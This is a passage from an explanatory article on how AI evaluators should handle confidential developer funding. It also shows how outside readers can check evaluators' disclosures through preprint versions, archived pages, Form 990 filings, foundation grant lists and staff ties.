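Disclosing a secret payment without naming the developer, as the organisation might do with contributors, works badly in a publication that compares companies. If a rating body wrote that one of the nine developers it had graded provided 8% of its revenue, readers would have to suspect all nine grades and could not tell whether the funder had done well.

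Confidentiality should therefore end before the organisation publishes anything that could affect the funder or its rivals. Under the contract, the developer's name can stay private until an agreed date or the first relevant publication, whichever comes sooner. If the developer won't accept this, the organisation can refuse the work, or take it and publish nothing on the subject until the restriction ends. Refusing will usually be better for an evaluator whose purpose is to inform the public about these companies. In its letter, the forum asks developers to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements and to let evaluators be open about the terms of their work.

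### Checks an outside reader can make

The easiest way to start checking disclosures is to compare earlier versions of a document. Preprint servers keep every version of a paper, and comparing the acknowledgements takes a few minutes. OpenAI's name first appeared in those of the FrontierMath paper on the day of the o3 announcement. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of many web pages, so a reader can check whether an organisation changed its conflict-of-interest policy or removed a funder from its list.

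American charities also file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read free on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. The form separates donations from income for services, lists board members and the best-paid staff, and shows whether the charity has a written conflict of interest policy.

Suppose the invented evaluator's tax return for an earlier year shows revenue of $8.0 million, with $6.8 million from donations and $1.2 million from services. The evaluator reports on its website that developers provided 3% of this revenue, or $240,000. The other $960,000 of service income may have come from governments, but a reader can fairly ask who paid it. The foundations the evaluator thanks list $5.0 million in grants to it, which leaves $1.8 million in donations, more than a fifth of its revenue, with no named source.

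There may be an innocent explanation. Private individuals may have given the $1.8 million. Charities also often record all of a multi-year grant in the year the funder promises it, so the two sets of figures may not match for a given year.

The returns have other limits:

- The public copy normally omits donors' names.
- Free tokens may not appear, because charities leave donated services out of the revenue they report on the form.
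- The return for 2026 may not arrive until November 2027, long after readers have used the reports written in 2026.
- A for-profit evaluator such as Apollo Research does not file one.

Funders' lists fill some of these gaps. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, and private foundations must name every recipient and amount in their tax returns. A reader can search these lists for the evaluator and compare the results with the funders it thanks. Money from a donor-advised fund, an account that a donor opens with a charity, is harder to trace. The charity's tax return names the recipient but not the donor who recommended the gift.

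Readers can check for staff ties to developers by comparing the names on a report with personal websites, professional profiles and the contributor lists in developers' system cards. Bak-Coleman found one researcher's past consulting for OpenAI this way. He built his larger map of evaluators' ties from similar public sources and linked each connection to its evidence. Readers can use the same method to check claims of independent review. For example, a member of METR's board was once a founding adviser to Transluce, which readers might want to know if either organisation reviewed the other's work.

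System cards also often name the outside organisations that tested a model, so a reader can check whether each has published its own account. SecureBio, for example, publishes a separate report or statement where it considers disclosure appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. A tester that has published nothing may have found nothing of interest, or its contract may forbid it to comment.

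Checks like these can prove that a disclosure is incomplete, but not that it is complete. A reader who finds a mismatch should ask the organisation about it before accusing anyone. A well-run organisation should be able to answer within a few days, because it needs the same figures for its own accounts.
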